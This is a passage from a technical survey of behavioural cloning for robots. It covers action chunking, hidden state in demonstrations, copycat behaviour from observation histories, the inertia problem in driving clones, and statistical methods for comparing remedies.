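1. In the simulated system the two runs converge. After i steps, the planned states differ by at most Cρⁱd, and the planned actions by at most LCρⁱd.
2. In the true system, the initial distance has shrunk to at most Cρ^ℓ d by the end of the chunk.
3. The effects of the differing actions fade too. Together they add at most LC²ℓρ^(ℓ−1) d.
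4. The chunk therefore multiplies the distance by at most ρ^ℓ (C + LC²ℓ/ρ).

The power ρ^ℓ eventually outweighs the polynomial in the brackets, so even a clone that reacts very sharply needs only a moderately longer chunk. Squaring the polynomial doubles the required length. The value of ρ matters more. Going from ρ = 0.9 to ρ = 0.99 multiplies the required length by about ten, and the length grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. A cup that stays wherever the hand pushes it has ρ = 1 for its position, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

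The third assumption is hard to check. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the implied model and policy form a stable pair, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that regularisation or the network's built-in tendencies might produce one. The bound also multiplies the prediction error over the whole chunk, which may rise with ℓ because later actions are harder to predict.

### Executing chunks compared with predicting them

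Zhang and colleagues tested their explanation on tool-hang, a difficult task in the robomimic collection of simulated robot manipulation tasks. They first trained a deterministic expert that received the full state of the scene instead of images. They then recorded 100 of its runs and used them to train several clones that differed only in their prediction horizon, H. They ran each clone on the task with values of ℓ from 1 up to its H.

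Executing slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate, while changing the prediction horizon had only a temporary effect. Better representations therefore cannot fully explain the benefit, because the network learns the same features whether the robot executes one predicted action or eight. The result also matches the theory that predicting a chunk gives a policy no protection if it executes only the first action.

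The arm in tool-hang receives target positions, so it is close to open-loop stable. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, is not, and its performance collapsed when Zhang and colleagues executed chunks of actions on it.

A small change to the example shows why. Let the true system be x′ = 1.1x + u, and let the clone have the right response, u = −0.2x, which reduces the growth factor to 0.9 when the clone observes the state at every step. If its implied model is slightly off, at x′ = 1.05x + u, a chunk of ℓ steps multiplies a deviation by 0.2·1.1^ℓ + 0.8·0.85^ℓ. This factor is 0.65 for ℓ = 8, 0.98 for ℓ = 16 and 1.99 for ℓ = 24, so a clone that corrects deviations with short chunks can amplify them with long ones. Any disturbance that arrives within a chunk also grows by 10% per step until the clone next observes the state. Noise injection suits such systems better because it improves the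 response itself.

### Pauses and hidden state

Suppose a person opening a drawer reaches the handle, waits nine steps to make sure of the grip, and pulls on the tenth. The image hardly changes during the wait. A policy that receives only the current image and samples from the recorded actions has a one in ten chance of pulling at each step. It has a 27% chance of pulling within the first three steps, possibly before the grip is firm, and a 4% chance of still waiting after 30 steps. A ten-step chunk that starts when the hand reaches the handle can reproduce the pause exactly.

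Zeng and colleagues argue that this kind of hidden state, rather than compounding error, is the main reason robots need to execute long chunks of actions. They trained diffusion policies on four simulated tasks: attaching a table leg, inserting a gear, pushing a T-shaped block, and operating kitchen fittings. Each policy received the last two frames, predicted 15 actions, and executed between 1 and 15 of them.

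With human demonstrations, intermediate chunks did best on all four tasks. With programmed or trained experts whose actions depended only on what the policy could see, the best chunk length ℓ was 1, and success fell almost steadily as ℓ grew. Intermediate chunks did best again in the table-leg task when the researchers made the programmed expert more like a person. This modified expert stayed in some stages of the task for a hidden number of steps, up to 16, and repeated its alignment movements up to three times.

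The failures with short chunks also fit this explanation. The robot hovered over the table leg and tried one plausible approach after another but never grasped it. In the kitchen, it moved towards the light switch, then turned towards a knob and collided.

To measure the role of compounding error, Zeng and colleagues varied the amount of data for the table-leg task. With 100 demonstrations from the expert without hidden state, the best chunk length was 4. With 200 demonstrations, chunks no longer had an advantage, and adding more data, up to 1,000 demonstrations, made little difference. Three rounds of 40 human-style corrections on the clone's own failures also changed the best length only slightly. When the expert had hidden state, the corrections had no noticeable effect on the best length, probably because they contained the same pauses and repetitions.

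This conflicts with the tool-hang experiment, in which chunks helped although the expert had no hidden state. Zeng and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The clones had at most 100 demonstrations, so compounding error may have been unusually large, which agrees with their result for 100 demonstrations. The expert also succeeded in only about 70% of its runs, and keeping only the successes can make the recorded actions depend on more than the visible state. Compounding error seems to matter most when data is scarce, and hidden state when people supply the demonstrations, but the evidence that more data reduces the effect of compounding error comes from one task.

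### Acting on old observations

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) separated committing to a plan from acting on old observations, which chunking combines. Their delayed policy makes a new decision at every step, but using the observation from d steps earlier. They built it from an ordinary chunking policy by always executing the (d + 1)th action of the chunk predicted d steps earlier.

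They tested it on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The human's action was easier to predict from the observation ten steps earlier than from the current one, a clear sign of hidden state. But chunks did not help most on the tasks with the most hidden state. On some tasks, a single-step policy predicted the human's actions about as well as a delayed one but still did far worse in rollouts. With 50 demonstrations per task, compounding error may explain this.

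The table gives success rates in percent on some of their benchmarks, using the best chunk length or delay for each. The last column gives the results when the robot executes the plain average of the overlapping predictions.

| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay | Averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 92.7 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 86.0 |
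| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 80.6 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 42.2 |

On Libero-90, the fixed delay beat chunks even though it involves as many decisions as the single-step policy, so having fewer decision points can't be what matters there. Lazzati and colleagues also prove that, if the system responds smoothly, delay limits compounding error as well as chunks do in the worst case. Ignoring constants, the bound on the growth is 2^T for a single-step policy and (k + 1)^(T/k) for a chunk or delay of k steps. For T = 20 and k = 10, that is about a million compared with 121.

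The earlier example gives the same result, because old observations weaken a wrong response just as executing a long chunk does. In that example, a delayed clone's action is 0.2·0.8^d times the deviation it saw d steps ago, and the true system removes 0.1 of the deviation by itself at each step. Deviations still grow with a delay of three steps, where the clone's factor is 0.102, but fade with a delay of four, where it is 0.08.

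The fixed delay fell short on robomimic. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that a chunking policy also works like an ensemble, a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel. It learns to predict each action from the current observation, from the previous one, and so on, and executing a chunk uses all these predictors in turn. To test this, they chose the delay at random at every step, which nearly matched chunking on tool-hang and matched or exceeded it in three tasks on a real robot arm, with 50 trials per method and task.

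If part of chunking's benefit comes from ensembling, an actual ensemble should help more. Combining several separately trained chunking policies raised success on Transport from 12.6% to 41.5% and on tool-hang from 75.2% to 87.6%, though each policy has to be trained and stored.

These tests ran at 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delay alone could not replace chunks, but treating every five actions as one improved performance a lot. People probably adjust their movements less than 50 times per second, so actions recorded this close together would belong to the same decision.

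### What longer chunks cost

If the robot executes ℓ actions at a rate of f per second, an event that happens just after an observation goes unnoticed for ℓ/f seconds. For eight actions at 10 per second, the delay is 0.8 seconds. An object on a belt moving at 10 centimetres per second travels 8 centimetres in that time. Zeng and colleagues report executed chunks of 0.5 to 1 second in leading systems. Even in their simulations, where nothing moved by itself, policies did best when they reacted at every step, as long as the expert had no hidden state. This is because grasps and contacts never go exactly as predicted, and reacting quickly corrects the difference.

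Computing a chunk also takes time. If a network needs 180 milliseconds and the robot executes 50 actions per second, the robot could execute nine actions before the new chunk is ready. It can stop and wait, but the demonstrations contain no such stops, and its arm may still be moving. It can instead continue with the old chunk if at least nine actions remain, but then the first nine actions of the new chunk are out of date when it arrives.

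The third drawback is a jump where two chunks meet. The new chunk may start from a position that the robot has already left, or it may follow a different strategy, such as passing an obstacle on the right when the previous chunk was heading left.

### Joining one chunk to the next

On their real robots, Zeng and colleagues handled the delay by skipping the first 180 milliseconds of each new chunk and moving in a straight line from the last old action to the first remaining new one. ACT's averaging also smooths the joins between chunks, but the average of a plan to go left and a plan to go right can lead straight into an obstacle. On tool-hang, the averaged predictions in the table did far worse than ordinary chunks, although that average weighted all predictions equally, unlike ACT's.

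Liu and colleagues' Bidirectional Decoding samples several chunks and searches for one that fits the previous plan, instead of averaging. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) summarises their analysis as showing that chunks make behaviour more consistent over time but slow the reaction to new events.

Real-time chunking, by Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), lets the robot keep moving while the policy computes. It borrows from image inpainting, in which a model fills in the missing part of a picture. The policy treats the actions that the robot will carry out in the meantime as fixed, and fills in the rest of the new chunk to continue them. A later version trains the policy to do this directly.

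Zeng and colleagues object that all such methods tie new actions to old ones. The methods may allow a shorter ℓ, but this tie still makes the robot slow to change its plan. When something sudden happens, such as a person reaching into the workspace, a smooth join can be worse than a jump because the robot should abandon the old plan.

### Varying the chunk length during a task

A long chunk does little harm while a hand moves through free space but can be risky when the hand makes contact. Several methods from 2026 therefore choose a new ℓ for each chunk.

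*VLA Knows Its Limits* presents AutoHorizon, a method for vision-language-action models, which are large robot policies that take images and a written instruction as input. These models use attention weights to select which parts of their input and output to combine, and AutoHorizon uses those weights to estimate how far ahead a chunk is usable. In a demonstration on a real robot, it used shorter chunks while the gripper was grasping or placing a cube.

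Another method, AAC, samples several chunks and looks for the point where they start to diverge. In its comparisons on two-armed tasks, *PACE* (2026) had AAC sample 20 chunks of 50 actions at every decision. The robot executed the first chunk up to that point, or further if the movement would otherwise have been too small. Sampling 20 chunks takes more computation than sampling one, which matters if the network is already slow.

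*Don't Throw Away the Tail* (2026) needs only the chunk the policy has already computed. It continues past the usual ℓ until the predicted velocity starts to fluctuate. The method is meant to make robots faster, so it lengthens chunks where this seems safe but does not shorten them to speed up reactions.

Reinforcement learning can also choose the length. *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) adds a small network that picks ℓ from the current observation and the predicted chunk, and trains it on whether each attempt succeeds. The original policy stays unchanged. *ExRL* (2026) uses the same idea and points out that choosing among a few lengths is a much smaller learning problem than correcting every action in a chunk. Both need practice runs on the task, so they take more effort than the other remedies here.

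None of these methods changes how the clone responds to a deviation or what observations it receives. If short chunks fail because of pauses in the demonstrations, a method that shortens chunks near contact may make the robot hesitate again just when it has to grasp.

### Choosing and testing a chunk length

The perturbation test with blind replay should come first. If offsets grow while the robot replays recorded actions, ℓ = 1 is the safest start. Otherwise, a sweep over several lengths is cheap, since one trained policy can serve for all of them:

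1. Set an upper limit from the task. If a robot has to respond within 0.5 seconds, executes 10 actions per second and needs 0.1 seconds to compute a chunk, ℓ can be at most 4.
2. Train a policy whose prediction horizon is at least as long as this limit.
3. Run it with ℓ = 1, 2, 4 and so on, from the same set of starting positions each time.
4. Push the robot, and separately the object, in the middle of a chunk. Compare the offsets at the ends of successive chunks, because they can rise and fall within one. In the first example with ℓ = 8, a deviation grows by 16% over three steps before it ends the chunk 4% smaller.
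5. Choose the shortest length that does about as well as the best one, and confirm it with fresh trials.

The sweep needs many trials. In simulation, Zeng and colleagues ran 500 for each length and saved version of a policy. On a real robot that had to slide a paper slip into a small bag, they ran 20 trials for each setting. With two frames of input, the success rates were 60%, 40% and 80% for executed lengths of 2, 4 and 8. The 95% interval for the 40% rate runs from 22% to 61%, so the dip may be chance. Distinguishing a true rate of 60% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence takes about 150 trials of each.

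If longer chunks clearly perform better, the failures at ℓ = 1 can help in choosing what to try next. A robot that hesitates or repeats a movement probably lacks information that the expert had. Cutting pauses from the recordings may help, and so may a longer history of observations. With a longer history, the same robot did best at ℓ = 2. A robot that drifts steadily off course needs to respond better to deviations, so more demonstrations or injected noise are more promising.

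A delayed policy is a useful extra test because it needs no new training. If it does as well as chunks, the robot doesn't need to commit to a whole plan, and the engineer can look for the shortest delay that works. But a delay of d steps postpones every reaction by d steps, so the same upper limit applies.

The sweep is worth repeating whenever the dataset grows, because a length tuned on a small dataset may make the robot needlessly slow to react after training on a larger one.

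## Using past observations without learning to repeat the last action

Executing actions in chunks gets a robot through a pause that it can't time from one image. Past observations can instead supply the information that the image lacks. A single camera frame doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving, a robot's arm may hide the cup it is reaching for, and an expert adding two spoons of sugar has to remember adding the first.

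Missing information can also cause drift. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to move a brick to the centre of a table, return to a neutral position, and then put the brick back where it came from. A policy with only four frames of history could not distinguish the stages, because a grasped brick looks the same on the way to the centre and on the way back. It switched between stages, and the resulting jerky motion led to collisions and failed grasps in unfamiliar states.

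Adding history to a cloned policy's input has often made the policy worse, because it learns to rely on past actions. Those actions predict the expert's next action well in the recordings, but in use they are the policy's own.

### How a clone scores 95% and never pulls away

Suppose a car can only brake or accelerate, and in 95% of recorded frames the expert repeats the previous frame's action. A policy that always repeats the last action is then 95% accurate, even on held-out recordings. It errs only when the expert switches, and each error lasts one frame because the next frame's history contains the expert's action. On the road, the history contains the policy's own actions, so once the policy has stopped at a red light, it keeps braking after the light turns green.

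A cloned driving policy can learn to repeat the last action even when that action isn't an input, since two successive images show whether the car has moved. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, expect this copycat behaviour when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and past actions are easy to recover from the observation history.

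A clone that also uses the traffic light as input can still get stuck. Suppose the expert waits 200 frames and moves off as soon as the light turns green. The network recognises every green light but misclassifies 2% of red frames as green. When the car is stationary and the network classifies the light as green, the recordings then contain about four misread red lights for every real start. Braking is correct in 80% of these frames, so the policy with the fewest errors on the recordings keeps braking. On the road, that policy brakes in every frame after the light has changed.

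A clone that copies its previous steering angle can accumulate small errors. Suppose it steers at 0.95 times the previous angle plus a correction from the image, which is always 0.1 degrees too far right. On a recording, the previous angle is the expert's, so the error stays at 0.1 degrees. In a rollout, the previous angle is the clone's own, so 95% of each error carries over to the next frame, and the total approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2 degrees unless the clone corrects it in response to new images.

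### When more input gave worse control

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a more general problem, in which a clone mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause. Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on.

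They tested this on MountainCar (a simple simulated driving task), the one-legged robot Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One clone received the previous action as an extra input, shown in the Atari games as a symbol on the screen. The other received random noise instead or, in the Atari games, the unaltered screen. Both had the same network and demonstrations, and both reached almost zero error on held-out data.

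With more demonstrations, the clone without the previous action as an input approached the expert's reward. The clone with that input needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the clone with that input had a lower held-out loss but earned less reward.

De Haan and colleagues had added the misleading input on purpose. They also cite a more natural case, a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues (2019) in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. It compared two clones with identical networks, only one of which received the car's past positions.

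| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven (higher is better) | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The collision counts vary widely, but all three driving measures favour the clone without history.

De Haan and colleagues find the misleading inputs by training one network on random subsets of its inputs, then using rollouts to find the subset that earns the most reward. Thirty inputs have about a billion subsets, so the method estimates each input's contribution separately by linear regression. The search took tens of runs on MountainCar and Hopper. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead decide which inputs to mask by varying the system's starting state, which requires neither rewards nor expert queries (*Initial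 State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*). They applied this to two simple control tasks.

### The inertia problem

A single speed reading can cause the same problem as a history of observations. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a clone in CARLA on one image, a route command and the car's current speed. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary in the next frame. The clone therefore associated low speed with not accelerating, so it stopped too often and struggled to start again. They call this the inertia problem.

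They attributed a failed trip to inertia if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures grew as they increased the training data from 2 to 100 hours. More of the same driving adds examples of cars waiting, but none of a car moving off after it has wrongly stayed still.

As a remedy, they added a second output that predicts the car's speed from the image. Both outputs share an image network, so training encourages that network to extract visual cues related to speed, such as free space and traffic lights. The clone then depends less on the speed reading. The table shows success rates with and without the second output on their NoCrash benchmark, where any substantial collision ends the trip.

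| Traffic | Training conditions | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% → 97% | 66% → 90% |
| Regular | 72% → 83% | 54% → 56% |
| Dense | 28% → 42% | 13% → 24% |

Each figure averages three test runs, whose differences mainly reflect randomness in the simulator. Training the same model twelve times with different random seeds gave a reported variance of 38% in dense traffic, so the gains there are uncertain. Some trips still failed because of inertia.

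### Making the shortcut less useful

ChauffeurNet's input includes the car's past positions, so the policy could learn to predict the next positions by extending the past motion. To discourage this, Bansal and colleagues removed the past motion from randomly chosen training examples. In those examples, the policy had to predict the next positions from the road, the traffic lights and the other vehicles.

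Even if past motion is randomly removed from some training examples, the policy still receives it in the others and in use. A flexible network can therefore learn to use the current scene when the past is missing and repeat the last action when it is present. In tests by de Haan and colleagues, randomly removing inputs helped on MountainCar and Hopper, but less than finding the misleading input and masking it. Random removal improved results on only one of the three Atari games, UpNDown.

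Wen and colleagues instead remove information about the previous action from the clone's internal features:

1. An encoder turns the observation history into features, and a decoder uses these to predict the next action, aₜ.
2. A third network, the adversary, tries to recover the previous action, aₜ₋₁, from the features. It also receives the correct aₜ.
3. The encoder and decoder train to predict aₜ well while making the adversary fail.

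The encoder and decoder minimise

(error in aₜ) − α · (adversary's error in aₜ₋₁) + λ · (information in the features),

where α and λ are weights that the designer chooses. The last term discourages the features from keeping any other unnecessary information about the past.

Giving the adversary the next action keeps the encoder from removing too much information about the last action. Suppose braking and accelerating are equally common and 95% of actions repeat the previous one. The last action then contains 1 bit of information, 0.71 bits of which it shares with the next action. The adversary already gets that shared part from the next action, so training pushes the encoder to remove only the remaining 0.29 bits.

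The method significantly improved clones on a range of simulated control tasks, but the experiments used small networks and no camera images. It also needed careful tuning, including different learning rates for the three networks.

A simpler approach gives more weight to frames in which the expert's action changes, as Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) do in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*. If 5% of frames contain a change and each counts 19 times as much as an ordinary frame, a policy that repeats the last action has a weighted accuracy of only 50%. This weighting outperformed earlier remedies on simulated robots with camera input and made observation histories useful for driving in CARLA. But a large weight can make an uncertain policy change actions too often, and some changes in human recordings are hand tremor.

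Training a network to make auxiliary predictions, such as the car's speed, can also make it perform worse. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot enter a seven-digit password on buttons whose positions changed from run to run. They trained its image encoder to predict how many buttons the robot had already pressed, which it needed to remember. The prediction improved on held-out demonstrations, but in rollouts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%. They conclude that the recordings contained too few kinds of history, so the network could infer the count from cues that were reliable only in the expert's runs.

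### Too much dependence on the past, or too little

Many newer policies may have the opposite problem from copying. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict each action from the one before, first on the expert's runs and then on the clone's. They divided the network's error on the expert's runs by its error on the clone's. A ratio above 1 means the clone's actions are more predictable than the expert's, which suggests copying.

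On three simulated manipulation tasks, the ratio was above 1 for policies that output a single action by regression and roughly 0.01 to 0.1 for diffusion policies. Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies make too little use of past actions. But a low ratio doesn't prove this, because random jumps between sampled actions also make the actions harder to predict.

Their remedy, past-token prediction, trains the policy to output its past actions as well as its future ones. This encourages the features to keep the information that the adversarial method removes:

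1. Train the image encoder with a short history.
2. Freeze it, and store its features for every recorded image.
3. Train the rest of the policy on long histories of these features, with both past and future actions as targets.
4. Optionally, sample several action sequences in use, and choose the one whose past actions best match those that the robot actually carried out.

On four real tasks that depended on memory, policies with history and past-token prediction had an average success rate of 70%, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies with the same history but no past-token prediction had success rates close to zero on three of the tasks.

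Agarwal and colleagues trained nearly 200 diffusion policies and found that past-token prediction could not fully explain this success. All their ordinary policies already predicted past actions, yet some still got worse with longer histories. Freezing the encoder helped on some tasks. The type of network also mattered a lot. A transformer similar to the one in Torne and colleagues' study largely failed, while a network that kept each time step's features separate and selected among them often worked.

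The amount of data also mattered. When the task was to put a square nut on a peg, longer histories reduced success with 50 demonstrations but did not reliably reduce it with 200. In one training run with 50 demonstrations and a different network, longer histories lowered both the held-out loss and the success rate. On two tasks designed to require memory, the policies that failed with long histories failed mostly at handling the object. Policies that moved it correctly usually also remembered where it belonged.

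When demonstrations are scarce, Agarwal and colleagues recommend starting training with short histories and gradually mixing in longer ones. This raised success by a factor of 1.25 to 2, depending on the task, over the best policy trained on a single long history. As in ChauffeurNet, the policy must sometimes act without the full past.

Sobol Mark and colleagues found behaviour in diffusion policies that looks like copying. In a marshmallow-scooping task, the cloned policy that saw past observations sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or grasped again after it had already succeeded, because it was replaying the demonstrations regardless of the scene.

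Their own method, BPP, gives the policy only the current image and images of a few key events. A vision-language model checks the wrist camera once per second for these events, such as the moment an open drawer reveals its contents. The table compares success rates on real robots.

| Task | Current image only | Full history | Full history with past-token prediction | Key events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
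| Searching drawers | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Two scoops of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Replacing a mug | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Stacking puzzle | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

Past-token prediction helped most where past actions indicate the stage of the task. When the robot searches drawers, past actions often don't indicate the stage, because the arm pulls away in the same way after finding a drawer empty and after missing a grasp. BPP is too slow for some decisions because its vision-language model takes 3 to 5 seconds to respond.

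Frozen encoders helped in some of Agarwal and colleagues' tasks but hurt performance in Sobol Mark and colleagues' test. Both studies found that more data helps. With enough demonstrations, the cloned policy given the full history matched BPP on the mug task.

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that most vision-language-action models still avoid the issue by acting on the current time step alone. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) gave such a model up to 54 seconds of past images and a written summary of earlier events. They report good performance without doing anything to prevent the model from copying past actions, and suggest that their large, varied dataset may be the reason. The dataset included policy rollouts and human corrections, so the model had also trained on histories that no expert would produce.

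Other recent work focuses more on supplying memory than on suppressing it. *ActMem-VLA* (2026) encodes the robot's executed actions as a memory, which would be risky if copying past actions were the main problem. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) passes past video directly to the model and succeeds in 58.3% and 70% of trials on two real tasks where the decisive evidence disappears before the robot acts. According to *ActMem* (2026), most memory methods provide past observations but leave the action network to infer what they imply for the next step.

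The evidence for copycat behaviour is strongest for regression policies with short histories. Diffusion policies can rely too little on past actions or replay whole sequences, depending on the network, the task and the amount of data.

### Causal error or covariate shift?

De Haan and colleagues attribute repeating the last action to a mistake about causes. The expert brakes because of a pedestrian, so a clone that uses only the true causes will keep working when the dashboard's brake light no longer matches the right action. Spencer and colleagues argue that the problem is just a form of covariate shift. The clone's actions affect its later inputs, so the inputs that best predict the expert's action can be the ones that change most in rollouts.

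If they are right, data in which the last action and the correct action disagree should cure the problem without removing any input. DAgger's results in de Haan and colleagues' experiments support this. It overcame the misleading input without any causal analysis, although it needed hundreds of expert labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. The inertia problem is also consistent with this, because the extra hours of driving did not contain the disagreement that the clone needed.

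The causal approach needs less data, since masking the misleading input worked with the original demonstrations and a few dozen test runs. But masking can also remove past information that the policy needs. For example, an expert who has started to pass an obstacle on the left should continue on the left, and a clone that has no record of that choice may waver between the two sides.

Covariate shift explains the failure better, but causal knowledge helps when the recordings don't show which policy is right. Suppose the expert always moves off the moment a light turns green. The rules "go when the light is green" and "repeat the last action unless the light has just changed" then fit the recordings equally well. If the clone misses the change, it starts a frame late under the first rule and never starts under the second. Reweighting the recordings can't distinguish the two rules. The designer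 must either remove the last action from the policy's inputs, knowing that drivers respond to the light, or have someone record a late start.

### Testing for copycat behaviour

These tests look for copying in different ways:

1. Score the clone separately on held-out frames in which the expert's action changes. In the 95% example, a clone that is right in every other frame but in only 20% of these still scores 96% overall.
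2. Compute the predictability ratio from rollouts. Using the previous nine actions, Wen and colleagues found ratios of about 3 on HalfCheetah and almost 40 on Humanoid. Clones with higher ratios tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. Because a low ratio may only mean jerky motion, it is worth watching those runs too.
3. Keep the current image and replace the past frames with frames from another moment. If the action follows the replaced frames and ignores a change in the traffic light, the clone is copying. Useful memory should respond in a specific way. When *SimpleMemVLA* masked one completed pick-and-place event, the policy's count fell by exactly one.
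4. Start the car at rest with a clear road ahead, and count how often it stays still for 8 seconds. For a robot arm, start from a pause in the middle of the task.

### When to leave history out

History should stay out unless the current observation lacks something specific that the expert used. This can be decided in four steps:

1. Train a clone without history and watch it fail. Repeated steps, lost objects and misjudged speeds suggest missing information, whereas steady drift calls for better recovery data.
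2. Add the narrowest input that supplies what is missing, such as the other car's velocity, a count of completed steps, or an image of one key event. Then repeat the tests for copying, since even a speed reading can cause it.
3. If only raw frames will do, train on histories of different lengths. With few demonstrations, be ready to go back to a short history.
4. Keep the history only if it raises the success rate in rollouts from the same starting positions. A lower held-out error doesn't count in its favour, because copying lowers that error too.

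## Combining remedies, and when to collect corrections on the policy's own mistakes

Most working systems combine several remedies. Codevilla and colleagues' driving policy, for example, used noise injection, side cameras and image augmentation. When such a system improves after someone adds a remedy, the remedy may not be the cause, because the new version often also has more data, longer training or a lucky random seed.

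### Finding out which remedy worked

A fair test changes one remedy and keeps everything else the same:

1. Fix the total demonstration time. If the plain clone learns from two hours of ordinary driving, the other version could learn from 105 minutes of ordinary driving and 15 minutes of recoveries. Count the expert's working time, including waiting and discarded runs.
2. Train both versions for the same number of steps. In the LaWanle junction tests, even the control improved with longer training.
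3. Train each version several times with different random seeds.
4. Run all the clones from the same set of starting positions.
5. Report the difference in success rate between rollouts of the two versions, with an interval.

Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 12 of 20 trials before a change and in 15 of 20 after it. The success rate has risen by 15 percentage points, from 60% to 75%. The standard error of this difference is

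√(0.6 × 0.4/20 + 0.75 × 0.25/20) ≈ 0.146,

so the 95% interval is 15 ± 1.96 × 14.6 points, or about −14 to +44. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives −13 to +40. The change may have made the robot much better or somewhat worse. Even if both policies had the same true success rate of 67.5%, their results would differ by three or more successes in roughly 40% of such comparisons.

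Using the same 20 starting positions for both policies helps, but this result still doesn't establish an improvement. At best, the new policy succeeds from all 12 starts where the old one succeeded and from three more. If the policies were equally good, three differences would all favor the same policy one time in four, and it would take six to bring that chance below 5%. With 150 trials of each policy and the same two success rates, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 4.5 to 25.5 percentage points and exclude zero.

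Running more trials of the same network doesn't show whether training it again would give the same result. If success rates vary between training seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference in success rate between one network of each kind has a standard error of about 7 points from seed variation alone. Training five networks of each kind and comparing their averages reduces this to about 3 points.

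*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated this variation for a driving policy tested in 433 scenes reconstructed from real recordings. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper counted a difference as real only if it exceeded 0.020 with three seeds, or 0.034 with one.

### Remedies that overlap or interfere

How much a remedy helps can depend on what else is in the system. Gao and colleagues trained their policy partly on states from its own rollouts. For most of these states, a program supplied a target path back to the lane. The others had only a penalty for planning to pass too close to a kerb or another road user. In an earlier version without target paths, adding the penalised states raised the score by 0.111. Removing them from the final version, which had target paths, changed the score by only 0.008.

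A remedy is therefore worth testing twice, once by adding it to the plain clone and once by removing it from the full system. With two remedies, this means testing all four combinations. Suppose the success rate is 40% with neither, 55% with the first and 60% with the second. If the gains simply added, using both would give 75%, so a result of 62% would suggest that the two remedies largely fix the same failures. Measuring this overlap as precisely as the difference between two versions takes twice as many trials per version, because the calculation involves four uncertain rates instead of two.

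Noise injection and action chunks can work well together. Zhang and colleagues trained clones on 50 expert runs of tool-hang and found that noise injection also helped policies that executed chunks. A perturbation test with blind replay shows whether a system is stable enough for this combination. Tool-hang is stable enough, but HalfCheetah isn't.

### Signs that the cheap remedies are exhausted

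For each failed rollout, an engineer can find the last moment when the expert could still have recovered and record the system's offset, direction and speed at that point. If most failures pass through states outside the range of the training disturbances, widening that range is the first thing to try. On-policy correction becomes attractive when wider disturbances would be dangerous, or when no simple push can produce those states, such as a cup wedged behind a half-open drawer.

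Failures that depend on how others react are harder to cover in advance. If a car merges too late, the driver behind may brake or swerve, but shifting the camera in an old recording doesn't produce that reaction. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) found that collisions accounted for about 80% of the routes that SimLingo, a camera-based driving model, failed on the CARLA benchmark Bench2Drive. Near-collisions were also much more common in SimLingo's rollouts than in its training data.

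Another sign that it's time to collect corrections on the policy's own mistakes is that more recovery data brings no improvement. One can test this by doubling the recovery data while keeping the rest of the training fixed. A small test often shows no clear difference, so the confidence interval for the change must be narrow enough to rule out a worthwhile gain. Contradictory labels or missing inputs can also prevent improvement, and on-policy data won't necessarily fix them.

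On-policy correction brings smaller gains in later rounds. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, five rounds raised the score by 0.142, but the last three together added only 0.027.

### When people label the robot's mistakes afterwards

In DAgger, a person may have to label the clone's states after a rollout, without controlling the robot. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, compared this with plain cloning. Ten people each trained a robot to separate one object from a group on a table, both by steering it themselves (plain cloning) and by labelling its own attempts (DAgger). With 60 trajectories, the success rate was 60% for plain cloning and 40% for DAgger, a statistically significant difference.

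People steering a robot see the result of each action and adjust the next one, but they lose this feedback when they label past states. In an earlier project, Laskey and colleagues had supervisors move a pink overlay on the image to show what the robot should have done. The supervisors had to imagine the effect of each action, and most found this very difficult. The resulting policy succeeded 90% of the time after 160 demonstrations, but training it again with other supervisors was hard.

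The robot's mistakes also led to states that needed more complex actions than the original task did. Under early policies, the robot spent much of its time in parts of the table that a trained robot would never need to visit.

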